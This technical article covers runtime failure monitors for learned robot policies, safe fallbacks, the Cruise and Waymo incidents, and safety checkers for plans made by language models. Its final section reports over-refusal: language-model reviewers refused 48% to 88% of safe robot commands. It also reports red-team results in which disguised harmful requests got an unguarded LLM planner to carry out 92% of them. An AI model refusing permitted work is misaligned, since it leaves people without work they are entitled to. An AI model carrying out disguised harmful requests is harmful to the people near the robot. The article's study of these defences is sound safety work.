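| It measures the distance 10 cm too long | May accept the error | Covered if ε is at least 10 cm | Covered, because the lidar supplies the distance |

When a glass panel blocks the robot's path, the lidar returns genuine points from behind the panel, so even a signed certificate shows a clear path. A robot that works near glass needs a sensor based on a different principle, such as ultrasound.

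## Can a robot detect that its learned policy is failing?

A robot can detect many failures of its learned policy, but often only with a detector that also interrupts runs that would have succeeded. One of the more widely tested detectors caught 91% of failed runs but also raised an alarm in 35% of successful ones. Checking that the path is clear won't catch most of these failures. If the warehouse robot has an arm that lifts boxes from a shelf, the arm may close its gripper beside the box, pick the wrong box or hover until time runs out, without going near an obstacle.

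### What a monitor can watch

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) sorts monitors by whether they watch the learned component's inputs, internal state or outputs, or the state of the whole vehicle. For a robot with a task to complete, a monitor can also track progress on that task.

| What the monitor watches | Sign of trouble when lifting a box | Failure it can miss |
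|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A camera image unlike those from successful runs | A wrong action on a familiar image |
| Internal state or uncertainty | Sampled grasps scattered all over the box | A confident mistake |
| Successive outputs | A planned path that keeps changing | A steady movement towards the wrong box |
| Task progress | A box still on the shelf after a minute | Sudden damage |
| Physical state | Too much force on the gripper | The wrong box, gently placed |

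A network's own confidence is a poor substitute for any of these. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021) points out that deep networks can be wrong even at 100% confidence.

### Unfamiliar inputs and internal features

Researchers call inputs that differ from the training data "out-of-distribution" (OOD). Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, recognize them with a method called random network distillation, which is one half of their detector FIPER:

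1. The policy's own image encoder turns the camera images into a list of numbers, the embedding.
2. A network with random weights that never change turns the embedding into a second list.
3. Before deployment, engineers train another network to reproduce this second list, using only embeddings from successful runs.
4. During operation, both networks process each new embedding. The distance between their outputs is the novelty score.

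The trained network learned to imitate the random one only on embeddings from successful runs, so their outputs tend to differ on other embeddings. FIPER adds up the scores of the most recent steps, because a single odd image is often harmless.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which can use several scores. The most consistent score comes from a model trained to turn familiar observations into random noise centred on zero. An unfamiliar observation ends up far from zero, and its score is the squared distance from zero.

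Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, compare the current embedding with stored ones from the training demonstrations. The similarity k of two embeddings is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With one stored embedding, the uncertainty score is

u = 1 − k² / (1 + λ),

where λ is a small constant such as 0.001. An identical observation scores almost 0, one with a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.75, and an unrelated one scores 1. With many stored embeddings, the formula becomes the variance of a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model, and accounts for overlap between them.

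Separate scores for each camera, the instruction and the robot's joints can also show which input is unusual. In simulation, blacking out the wrist camera raised that camera's score and left the scores of the other raw inputs unchanged. When the robot's reported hand position was off by 3 cm, the score for the robot's state detected the error every time, while one of the two scores for the whole policy never did. The separate scores did not detect an instruction that named objects absent from the scene, because the instruction and the scene were each familiar. Scores taken after the network had combined its inputs did detect this mismatch.

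### Uncertainty about the action

Two policies trained on the same demonstrations tend to agree in situations the demonstrations cover well and may differ elsewhere. Their disagreement can therefore serve as an uncertainty score, but calculating it requires a second policy. For 500 starting situations, Keller and colleagues needed 38.8 minutes of GPU time to calculate the disagreement and 0.8 minutes for their fastest single-policy score. The faster score distinguished altered starting observations from normal ones about as well. It ranked the altered observation higher 81% of the time, compared with 80% for disagreement and 50% for guessing.

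A robot can also measure a single policy's uncertainty by sampling many action chunks from the same images. The second half of FIPER divides the space around the gripper into cells, counts how many samples fall into each, and calculates the entropy, which is low when the samples cluster in a few cells. If half the samples go left of an obstacle and half go right, the variance is large but the entropy is only 1 bit, because there are two clear plans. If the samples spread evenly over eight cells, the entropy is 3 bits. FIPER raises an alarm only if both the novelty score and the entropy are too high.

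Keller and colleagues found that entropy was a poor guide to which situations a policy should hand over. They scored only the starting situation, while FIPER monitors the whole run, so the two results are compatible.

### Consistency and progress

A policy can take familiar images and still behave erratically. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, detect this with a consistency check called STAC, part of their monitor Sentinel:

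1. At each call, the policy samples a batch of action chunks, for example 256.
2. At the next call, it samples another batch. Part of each batch covers the same future moments.
3. STAC calculates a statistical distance between the two sets of actions for those moments.
4. It adds up these distances over the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

STAC compares whole batches, so it doesn't raise an alarm just because two random samples differ. But Römer and colleagues point out that it can raise a false alarm when the robot makes a decision. Before the robot chooses a side of an obstacle, half of the samples may go left. Once it has chosen, nearly all of them may go left, so the distance between batches jumps although nothing is wrong. STAC's running total also grows with time, and a failed run usually continues until the time limit, so part of STAC's success may come from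 measuring how long the run has lasted.

A robot that moves steadily but puts the box in the wrong place can pass the consistency check. Sentinel therefore also sends a video of the run so far to a vision-language model, with a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and asks whether the robot is failing. In a simulated box-closing task, GPT-4o wrongly reported a failure in every successful run when given only one image, but in only 9% of them when given the video. It took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is acceptable when a robot is hovering but too slow when it is about to knock something over.

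A monitor can check the robot's physical state without examining the policy. Cofer describes an aircraft that uses a neural network to estimate the centreline's position from camera images as it taxis. Separate monitors use satellite positioning, conventional image processing or inertial sensors to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line. A selector picks the monitor with the highest confidence, and if the predicted deviation is too large, the aircraft slows down or stops. Such a monitor needs a measurable limit, which is easy to define for taxiing on a runway but harder for folding a towel well.

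### Setting the threshold from successful runs

Failures are varied and may be dangerous to collect, so all three of these failure detectors set their thresholds using only successful runs. The method is conformal calibration. In its simplest form, engineers record M successful runs and note the highest score in each. They choose an acceptable false alarm rate δ, sort the M values from lowest to highest, and use the value at position

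⌈(M + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 runs and δ = 5%, this is the 49th value. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places among the old and new values. It exceeds the threshold only in the top two places, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%.

The guarantee covers false alarms over a whole run, averaged over all the sets of 50 runs the engineers might have recorded. About one set in twenty would produce a threshold with an actual false alarm rate above 9%. The guarantee doesn't cover runs under new conditions, and it sets no minimum detection rate, so a detector that never raises an alarm would satisfy it.

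The number of runs also limits how low δ can be. With ten runs, δ must be at least 1/11, or 9.1%, because the formula would require an eleventh value for any smaller δ. Agia and colleagues set their real-robot threshold at the 95th percentile of ten runs, which is too few for a 5% guarantee.

Scores often rise and fall during a normal run, for example when the gripper touches the box. Xu and colleagues therefore let the threshold vary with time. They use some of the successful runs to find the average score at each moment and the rest to set the threshold's margin above that average. The guarantee still applies to the whole run because they base the margin on each run's largest deviation.

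Römer and colleagues got their best overall results from a threshold that treats each moment separately, which doesn't guarantee a limit on the false-alarm rate over a whole run. If a run had 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of successful runs would trigger at least one.

### Detection rates and false alarms

The table gives Sentinel's results for a real robot pushing a chair and FIPER's averages over three simulated and two real tasks. A false alarm here is an alarm in a run that succeeded.

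| Detector | Runs tested | Failures detected | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC alone | 20 | 80% | 10% | 9.8 s |
| Sentinel (STAC and video check) | 20 | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s |
| FIPER, threshold set for each moment | 1,540 | 91% | 35% | 30% of the time limit |
| FIPER, guaranteed time-varying threshold | 1,540 | 72% | 16% | 47% of the time limit |

Sentinel's figures come from ten failed and ten successful runs. At 95% confidence, its true detection rate could be as low as 69% and its false alarm rate as high as 45%. The simulations give stronger evidence that the two checks complement each other. When the policy failed by making no progress, STAC alone detected 44% of failures, while the two checks together detected 93%.

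FIPER's averages weight every task equally, so the 40 real runs count for two fifths of the result. In the simulated tasks, which supplied the other 1,500 runs, the version without a guarantee raised false alarms in 38% to 56% of successful runs. Römer and colleagues also chose each method's window length and threshold type based on its results on these tasks, which probably makes the figures somewhat optimistic. Requiring both scores to be high was still clearly useful, because with the same type of threshold, raising an alarm when either score alone was high caught every failure but interrupted 95% of successful runs.

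Even FIPER's guaranteed threshold had a false-alarm rate of 16%, compared with an average target of 5.5%. About 70% of the test runs took place under altered conditions, which the guarantee does not cover. Römer and colleagues also used one set of runs both to train the novelty score and to set its threshold, but the proof requires separate sets.

Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on 2,000 runs in simulation and 50 on real robots. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm. With the best score chosen for each test, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. A figure of 76% could mean 76% detection with 24% false alarms, or 95% detection with 43% false alarms. Their preferred score took at most 0.04 s per step. STAC took 1.45 s on the same GPU, so Xu and colleagues left it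 out of their real-robot tests, although Agia and colleagues describe its computational overhead as negligible.

These times count from the start of the run, so they don't show how much warning the robot gets before harm occurs. In one of Xu and colleagues' simulated tasks, the score jumped just as the part slipped from the gripper, which was too late to prevent the drop but early enough to prevent a second mistake.

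### One working day

Suppose the warehouse arm lifts one box a minute for eight hours and fails 5% of the time, or on 24 of its 480 runs. At FIPER's average rates without the guarantee, the monitor catches 22 of the failures and raises about 160 false alarms, one every three minutes. Nearly nine out of ten alarms are false. If a worker needs two minutes to check each alarm, checking the false ones takes more than five hours.

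The guaranteed threshold produces 73 false alarms, but the monitor misses seven failures instead of two. Sentinel's 10% false-alarm rate still produces 46. A rate that sounds low for a single run can be unworkable for a robot that repeats a short task all day. The builder would need a rate of 1 in 456 to limit false alarms to an average of one a day, which requires at least 455 successful runs by the calibration formula.

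### Flagging the unfamiliar and flagging errors

A monitor that perfectly recognizes unfamiliar images would still be a poor detector of errors. Suppose a box detector processes 1,000 images, of which 100 show unfamiliar packaging. It gets 30 of the unfamiliar images and 18 of the 900 familiar ones wrong. The monitor flags only the 100 unfamiliar images, so it catches 30 of the 48 errors and raises 70 false alarms.

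Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should judge a monitor by how many incorrect predictions it rejects. In their experiments on popular datasets, very good results at spotting unfamiliar inputs could give a false impression of safety, and ranking monitors by this ability failed to identify the one that detected errors best.

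The same problem occurs with robot policies. In Agia and colleagues' box-closing test, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs with boxes of unfamiliar sizes and proportions. Three monitors that compared image embeddings raised an alarm in all of these successful runs, while STAC, which monitors the policy's actions, did so in about 7%. In Xu and colleagues' tests on real robots, most methods with thresholds set under familiar conditions also flagged too many successful runs when the towel started out crumpled or was a new colour. Xu and colleagues note that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures. Recalibrating with successful runs from the new conditions helped, but a builder can do this only for changes known in advance.

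In Keller and colleagues' simulations, more unusual inputs generally led to more failures, but not consistently. Mild image noise raised the wrist camera's score with no observed drop in the success rate. Among the alterations that their best score detected almost perfectly, some lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points, while others made the policy fail completely.

### Why better training can weaken a monitor

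Engineers could respond to the errors in the packaging example by retraining the detector on the unfamiliar packaging. If the monitor stays the same, the figures per 1,000 images might change as follows:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on images the monitor flags | 30 | 3 |
| Errors on other images | 18 | 18 |
| Share of errors the monitor catches | 63% | 14% |
| Errors left undetected | 18 | 18 |
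| False alarms | 70 | 97 |

The detector makes less than half as many errors, but the number of undetected errors doesn't change. Training has mainly removed errors the monitor would have caught. If every alarm leads to a safe stop, the robot is no safer than before, and more of its stops are unnecessary. Recalibrating the monitor would remove many false alarms but wouldn't help it catch the remaining 18 errors.

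Keller and colleagues observed a similar effect when they used uncertainty scores to decide which starting situations to hand to a stronger policy. They rated each score on a scale where 0 means no better than random choice and 1 means as good as the best choice in hindsight. When the original policy succeeded 24% of the time, the four best scores were rated 0.63 to 0.65. After further training raised the policy's success rate to about 50%, they were rated only 0.20 to 0.39.

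At first, the policy had no demonstrations for seven of the ten tasks and almost always failed them, so recognizing an unfamiliar task was enough to predict failure. Later, 44% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between repeated runs from the same starting situation, which no score based on the starting images can predict. This is another reason to remeasure detection coverage after every retraining.

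### From an alarm to a better outcome

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, a 2022 paper, proposes three measures for a monitored system. Safety gain is the improvement over having no monitor, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the useful operation lost. The earlier warehouse monitor, which catches 90% of missed obstacles, has a safety gain of 691 failures avoided per million obstacles, a residual hazard of 309 failures and an availability cost of about 20,000 needless stops.

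Keller and colleagues' simulated referral tests come closer than detection rates to measuring this whole effect. In one test, they altered the images, instructions or scene before the robot started. The original policy succeeded in 58% of the altered situations, and a stronger policy trained on the same kinds of alteration succeeded in 71%. Keller's team then used their best uncertainty score to decide which situations, altered or unaltered, to hand to the stronger policy. The original policy could keep about 76% of them while overall success stayed within two percentage points of what the stronger policy achieved alone.

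The stronger policy took over before the robot had moved, so the test doesn't show whether it could rescue a run that was already going wrong. When something hid most of the target object from the main camera, switching to the stronger policy lowered the success rate by 9 percentage points. In that case, an alarm that correctly recognized the unusual image and triggered the switch would have made the result worse.

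## What should the robot do after a fault is detected?

A fallback should make the robot safe using only parts that the fault can't have disabled. For a wheeled warehouse robot, this usually means slowing down and then stopping. A drone or a walking robot must keep controlling its motors until it has landed or sat down. On a public road, a stopped vehicle can block an ambulance, but moving it out of the way can also do harm. Both have happened with robotaxis in San Francisco.

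### Seven fallbacks

The table shows the main fallbacks applied to the warehouse robot. The calculations assume the robot is moving at 2 m/s when the alarm comes, responds after 0.2 s and can brake at 2 m/s².

| Fallback | Time needed | Parts that must still work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut power to the motors | 1.2 s if spring-loaded brakes clamp the wheels; about 10 s of coasting without them | The power switch and any brakes | Unsafe for a robot that needs power to stay up |
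| Controlled stop | 1.2 s, or 2.2 s with gentle braking | Motor controller, wheel sensors, brakes | The robot may block the way |
| Reduced speed or force | About 1 s to slow to 0.5 m/s | The same, plus one sensor that detects obstacles | The hazard may remain |
| Simpler behaviour, such as driving slowly to a parking bay | 1 minute for 30 m | The same, plus a map and position estimate | The route may be blocked |
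| Learned recovery, such as another attempt at a grasp | A few seconds per attempt | Cameras, computer, learned policy, motors | It may repeat the mistake |
| Second full channel | A fraction of a second | Separate sensors, computer and power supply | One cause may disable both channels |
| Handover to a person | Seconds to minutes, with no upper limit | Radio link, cameras, a free operator | Many robots may need help at once |

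If the robot's main computer stops responding, a fallback that runs on that computer is useless. The robot then needs a separate circuit that can apply the brakes, or a complete second channel.

The fallback can also cause failures itself. In the earlier monitor example, one emergency stop in a hundred spilled a load, which caused 209 of the 309 failures per million obstacles. If gentle braking at 1 m/s² spilled a load in only one stop in a thousand, the total would fall to about 121. But the braking distance would double from 1 m to 2 m, so the monitor would have to detect the same failures a metre earlier.

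A learned recovery suits mistakes that do no immediate harm. If the arm closes its gripper beside a box, it can open the gripper, back away and try again. But if unfamiliar packaging caused the mistake, the next attempt may fail in the same way, so the builder should limit the number of attempts and keep a stop available that doesn't depend on the learned policy.

### Robots that fall when they lose power

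A drone that switches off its motors at a height of 20 m hits the ground about two seconds later, at nearly 20 m/s. Landing at 2 m/s takes ten seconds, and the battery, the motors and the balance controller must work throughout. The drone therefore has to begin this fallback while it still has enough charge to finish landing.

A walking robot has even less time. If it is 1.7 m tall and falls like a rigid rod from a lean of 5 degrees, its head hits the floor at 7 m/s after about 1.2 seconds. The robot could sit or kneel before cutting power, but this needs working leg motors, joint sensors and balance control. If the balance controller itself has failed, the robot will probably fall, and the remaining protection is to keep people out of its reach.

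According to a proposal published by the British standards body BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. Under its definition, a robot has actively controlled stability if it needs active control to stay balanced and may become unstable without power.

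The new standard is still in preparation. ISO (2025) had a working draft in June 2025, and by June 2026 ISO had started consultation on a committee draft (stage 30.20). According to its public abstract, the standard is meant to address all significant hazards, but the abstract gives no rules for stopping, sitting down or falling. The standard will cover only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so a humanoid that loads a dishwasher in somebody's home would be outside its scope.

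Humanoid makers don't yet have a finished standard for a safe loss of balance. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* describes multi-day meetings where manufacturers and safety engineers debate the draft. Novanta, a component supplier that takes part, says that designing safety systems for machines that can lose stability is a challenge that fixed industrial robots don't pose.

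### Slowing down before stopping

Graded degradation means that the robot gives up only as much speed or function as the fault requires. Engineers often describe it with a state machine, a list of states and the events that move the robot between them. The warehouse robot could use these four:

| State | What the robot does | What triggers it | Condition for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Drives at up to 2 m/s | Completed recovery from the slow state | Any alarm |
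| Slow | Drives at up to 0.5 m/s, with a laser scanner checking the path | An alarm about the camera detector | To normal after 5 m of driving without an alarm |
| Stopped | Brakes and waits | An obstacle in the scanner's path, or a second fault | To slow once the path is clear and all but the camera fault are resolved |
| Locked | Brakes hard and cuts motor power | Physical contact, a scanner failure or a dead computer | To slow after a person has inspected and released the robot |

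At 0.5 m/s, the robot needs only about 16 cm to stop, including the 0.2 s delay. If the scanner also misses a pallet, the robot hits it with one sixteenth of the energy it would have at 2 m/s. A false alarm now delays the robot by about eight seconds, compared with 30 seconds for the automatic stop and restart in the first section.

Returning to normal operation requires more than the alarm ending. A robot facing a blank wall may have no alarms only because nothing in the image is difficult. The robot therefore drives 5 m slowly first, which tests the camera detector on changing images while the scanner protects the robot. This requirement also prevents rapid switching between modes, like the stricter return condition of a Simplex controller. After physical contact, the robot should stay stopped however long it goes without an alarm, because something may be trapped under it.

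### A parcel van and a delivery robot

In *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving*, Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2023) built graded degradation into an automated parcel van. A monitor uses the van's speed and steering angle to calculate a zone around its braking path. If the lidar finds an obstacle in this zone, or a camera image isn't sharp enough, the van makes an emergency stop.

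The van has five modes: full autonomy, limited autonomy, remote driving, driving by a person on board, and emergency stop. Only a safety driver can release the emergency brake, by choosing one of the other modes. Limited autonomy is for places such as a narrowing in the road, where the roadsides lie inside the normal safety zone. The remote driver checks the scene and lets the van continue at a lower speed with a smaller zone. Because this weakens the safety check, the remote driver shares responsibility for the van.

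Aniculaesei and colleagues tested the design on a one-eighth-scale model car and a full-size vehicle. In one laboratory scenario, leaves covered the camera. The remote driver could recognise the problem but not remove the leaves, so the plan was to ask the postman to do it. On a test track, the team drove the full-size vehicle towards a stationary obstacle at about 5 to 20 km/h. After they adjusted the zone and the detector, the vehicle stopped at least a metre short of the obstacle and completed several laps without an unnecessary emergency stop. These tests show that the parts work together, but the team gives no failure rates and left quantitative tests and moving obstacles to future work.

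A robot may also develop a second fault while it is dealing with the first. Schrick, Hinckeldeyn and colleagues (2025), in *A microservice based control architecture for mobile robots in safety-critical applications*, address this at Hamburg University of Technology with a global error state:

1. Separate programs handle functions such as driving, localization and diagnostics. Any of them can report an error to a central program called Mission Control.
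2. Mission Control puts the robot in the error state and switches off functions that the error makes unusable. If the robot loses contact with the remote controller, for example, remote driving goes off but the horn and localization stay on.
3. Mission Control records any further errors. The robot resumes its previous state only when all of them are resolved.

An operator can also interrupt autonomous driving at any time. After the operator gives control back, the robot waits for a set time before it drives off.

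Schrick and colleagues used the architecture in a robot that carried internal mail on public roads and pavements in northern Germany. Their implementation had 13 states, two error scenarios and 345 unit tests. The robot passed two assessments by the inspection agency TÜV Nord, the first covering hardware, remote control and diagnostics, and the second covering autonomous driving. This is good evidence that a robot of this kind can satisfy an independent inspector, but Schrick and colleagues don't report how many faults occurred in service or how the robot handled them. German law also required an operator to monitor it, so the project doesn't show how safe the robot would be without one.

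Mission Control remains a single point of failure. If it crashes while the robot is driving, the other programs may never receive the message that should stop them. A builder could have the motor controller brake whenever it receives nothing from Mission Control for 0.1 s. At 2 m/s, the robot would travel another 20 cm before braking.

### The car that pulled over

In automated driving, a minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that a vehicle should reach when it can't continue its trip. Pulling over is a common fallback because a stopped car is usually less of a hazard at the side of the road than in a traffic lane, but pulling over made a serious accident worse in San Francisco on 2 October 2023.

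A human-driven vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and stopped within two seconds. It then drove forward about 20 feet (6 m), at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h), with the pedestrian underneath. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed these events in an analysis that Cruise (2024) submitted to the California Public Utilities Commission.

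Exponent found that the software tracked the pedestrian's position inaccurately and wrongly concluded that the collision was on the car's side. This triggered a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software didn't accept the position as a place to stop. So the fallback relied on the same tracking and map as ordinary driving.

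The pedestrian's legs remained visible to a side camera, and the software detected them briefly but didn't classify or track them. A much simpler check stopped the car after detecting that the left rear wheel was turning differently from the others. The accumulated difference triggered an immediate stop 5.8 seconds after the impact, and the car came to rest three seconds later.

Exponent concluded that the first impact might have been unavoidable, but that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), however, argues that the car had several possible ways to avoid the first impact. It adds that waiting for remote confirmation before moving again could have prevented the dragging. Cruise says in its summary that it updated the software and filed a recall in November 2023.

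### When every robot needs help at once

Waiting for a person works only if somebody is free to answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests created a backlog, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited.

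In a later filing, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the remaining cases, staff or others had to retrieve the car by hand. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion.

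*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents with automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The agency cautions that it is hard to separate the effects of stalled cars from those of the power cut, and that its staff probably undercounted the incidents.

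Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. Clearing a whole fleet from the streets can take hours, even though a single car can stop in seconds. Stanford CIS noted that stalled robotaxis also blocked one another. Remote workers may therefore have to free them in a particular order.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The long waits support his view, but Waymo had designed the cars to request confirmation at dark signals, and it has since changed that design.

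Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose one operator looks after 100 warehouse robots and needs a minute per request. If each robot asks for help once every ten hours, the operator is busy only a sixth of the time. If a power cut then makes every robot ask after each ten minutes of driving, the operator can still help only one robot a minute. Each robot therefore gets help once every 100 minutes, driving for ten of them and spending the other 90 waiting or getting help. About ten operators could keep up, or one could just about cope if the robots asked a tenth as often.

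Waymo chose to reduce its cars' requests for confirmation. It can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there need fewer confirmations. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals also triggers an internal alert. San Francisco wants regulators to go further and require companies to expand their emergency plans as their fleets grow and test those plans with local agencies.

An event that makes robots request help can also prevent them from getting it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage disrupted cellular networks, and Waymo's facilities lost power. Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests, but a larger disaster could cut the connection entirely. A robot should therefore have another fallback if nobody answers within a set time. The warehouse robot could drive slowly to the nearest bay if its scanner works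 and it hasn't touched anything. After a collision, it should stay where it is, even if it blocks the aisle.

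## How are the plans of language models checked before a robot acts?

A checker compares the plan with the robot's list of tested skills and a set of safety rules, and blocks or repairs any plan that fails. A plan that fails at this stage needs no emergency fallback, because the robot hasn't moved yet. How many unsafe plans get through depends heavily on the rules and the test. One checker, RoboGuard, let through about 2% of disguised harmful requests in its developers' simulations but accepted 39% of unsafe commands in another team's benchmark.

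### A menu of tested skills

A language model that plans for a robot usually chooses from a set of skills, such as `goto`, `pick` and `place`, instead of controlling the motors. Each skill runs a controller or learned policy that engineers can test separately. *SLoSa* (2026) defines each skill by its preconditions, which must be true before it starts, and its effects. For `pick(bin_12)`, the preconditions could be that the robot is in the right aisle and its gripper is empty, and the effect is that it holds the bin. A simple program can go through the plan, update these facts after every step and find the first step whose preconditions aren't met. It would reject a plan that picks up a second bin before putting down the first.

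Many systems arrange the skills in a behaviour tree. As *ORDER* (2026) explains, a regular signal called a tick travels down from the root, and each node returns success, failure or running. A sequence node runs its branches in order, while a fallback node tries the next branch when one fails. The warehouse robot's tree could allow three attempts at picking up a bin and then call a worker if they all fail. A state machine can do the same, but it becomes harder to extend as states are added.

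In *From Dialogue to Execution* (2026), the language model may use only a fixed set of node types, and every node that moves the robot has its own learned policy. *BTGenBot-2* (2026) checks each generated behavior tree against the robot's skills before running it. If the tree's retries and fallbacks fail, the language model writes a new branch, which must pass the same check.

Limiting the model in this way can also help the robot finish its task. In the complex-scene task of *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026), a real robot succeeded 60% of the time when a task graph fixed the order of the model's actions, 40% without the graph, and 10% when it followed a hand-written script. But a tree made entirely of tested skills can still send the robot into a closed aisle, so the plan also needs a check against safety rules.

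### From a written rule to a violation

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe how RoboGuard does this:

1. Engineers write general rules in plain language, such as "avoid hazardous areas", and describe the robot's skills.
2. The robot builds a map of regions, objects and the connections between them.
3. A language model applies the rules to the current map and writes the resulting constraints in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds terms such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. This model never receives the user's instruction, so a hostile user can't address it directly.
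4. Software turns the constraints into an automaton, a small state machine that reads the plan one action at a time.
5. If the automaton accepts the plan, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard withholds the plan and enforces the safety constraints instead.

Suppose the warehouse has two rules, "never drive with the arm raised" and "never enter a closed area", and the map marks aisle 4 as closed. In LTL, they become

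G(raise_arm → (¬goto U lower_arm))

G ¬goto(aisle_4)

where G means "always", → "implies", ¬ "not" and U "until". The first formula therefore forbids driving anywhere between raising the arm and lowering it. The language model proposes this plan:

| Step | Action | Arm position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `goto(aisle_7)` | Down | Allowed |
| 2 | `raise_arm` | Up | Allowed |
| 3 | `pick(bin_12)` | Up | Allowed |
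| 4 | `goto(packing)` | Up | Violates the first rule |
| 5 | `lower_arm` | Down | Too late |

Each action is harmless by itself, and only the order breaks the rule. Swapping steps 4 and 5 repairs the plan.

Other systems check at a different point or respond differently to a failed check. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) was an early use of LTL constraints on robots controlled by language models. Its system checks each action as the model proposes it, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026). SELP translates the user's command into LTL several times, chooses one formula by vote, and blocks any action that would violate it. SafeGate (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, 2026) allows a limited number of repairs before it refuses a plan. It can also ask the user a question before any planning starts.

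### Unsafe plans executed and useful plans lost

Ravichandran and colleagues tried each method of attack 210 times in simulation to get a robot to do something harmful. The unguarded planner carried out only 1.3% of openly harmful requests because the language model refused the rest. When an automated attacker disguised the requests, the planner carried out 92.3% of them. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%, or 5.2% when the attacker could see its map and constraints. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 disguised requests, so we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 8% would get through.

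RoboGuard didn't block any of the safe tasks, but there were only ten in each setting, and most, such as finding a place to sit, had little to do with the rules. The result is weak evidence about how many useful plans a checker would block.

In SafeGate, a language model lists the hazards of the command, the place and the person involved. A fixed program then matches these hazards to a library of safety conditions and decides whether to accept the command, refuse it or ask the user. Obi and colleagues tested SafeGate on 230 commands, including 83 safe and 100 unsafe ones.

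| Check | Unsafe commands accepted | Safe commands refused or questioned |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0% | 7% |
| SELP | 26% | 14% |
| RoboGuard | 39% | 25% |
| GPT-4o as reviewer | 0% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as reviewer | 0% | 88% |

RoboGuard probably did so much worse here because the hazards were different. Its developers had tested it on seven harmful behaviours that its rules were meant to cover. Obi and colleagues included commands such as one to bring someone a bottle with unknown contents, which breaks no written rule. SELP can miss such hazards too, because it derives its formula from the command itself.

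SafeGate's result also calls for some caution because its developers wrote both the benchmark and the first version of the hazard library. SafeGate asked the user about ambiguous commands only 28% of the time, compared with 91% for GPT-4o. The benchmark covers only the decision on the command. Obi and colleagues tried the later plan check and the monitoring during execution on a real robot, but they report only qualitative results.

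Some instructions mix useful and harmful requests, and refusing them outright loses the useful part. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, give the example of an instruction to leave an oven on with its door open and put the oven mitt on the counter. Their system, RuleGraph, splits the instruction into parts, judges each part in the context of the whole and plans only for the legitimate ones. On 97 long mixed instructions, it let no harmful plan through and completed the legitimate part 83.5% of the time, the highest completion rate of all the methods they compared. In the oven example, RoboGuard accepted the dangerous part, while another checker, SafePlan, refused the whole instruction. RuleGraph refuses an instruction outright only if it finds no safe goal that the robot can reach within the rules. It plans and judges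 separately for each relevant rule, so a long list of rules could make it slow.

### Mistranslated rules

The automaton guarantees only that a plan satisfies the formulas, and the formulas may not express what the engineers intended. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute RoboGuard's failures to missing or wrong constraints, for example in cases where the language model had to recognize that a hammer can be a weapon. In one set of tests, 4.3% of attacks succeeded when the model reasoned step by step before writing the constraints, and 12.8% when it didn't.

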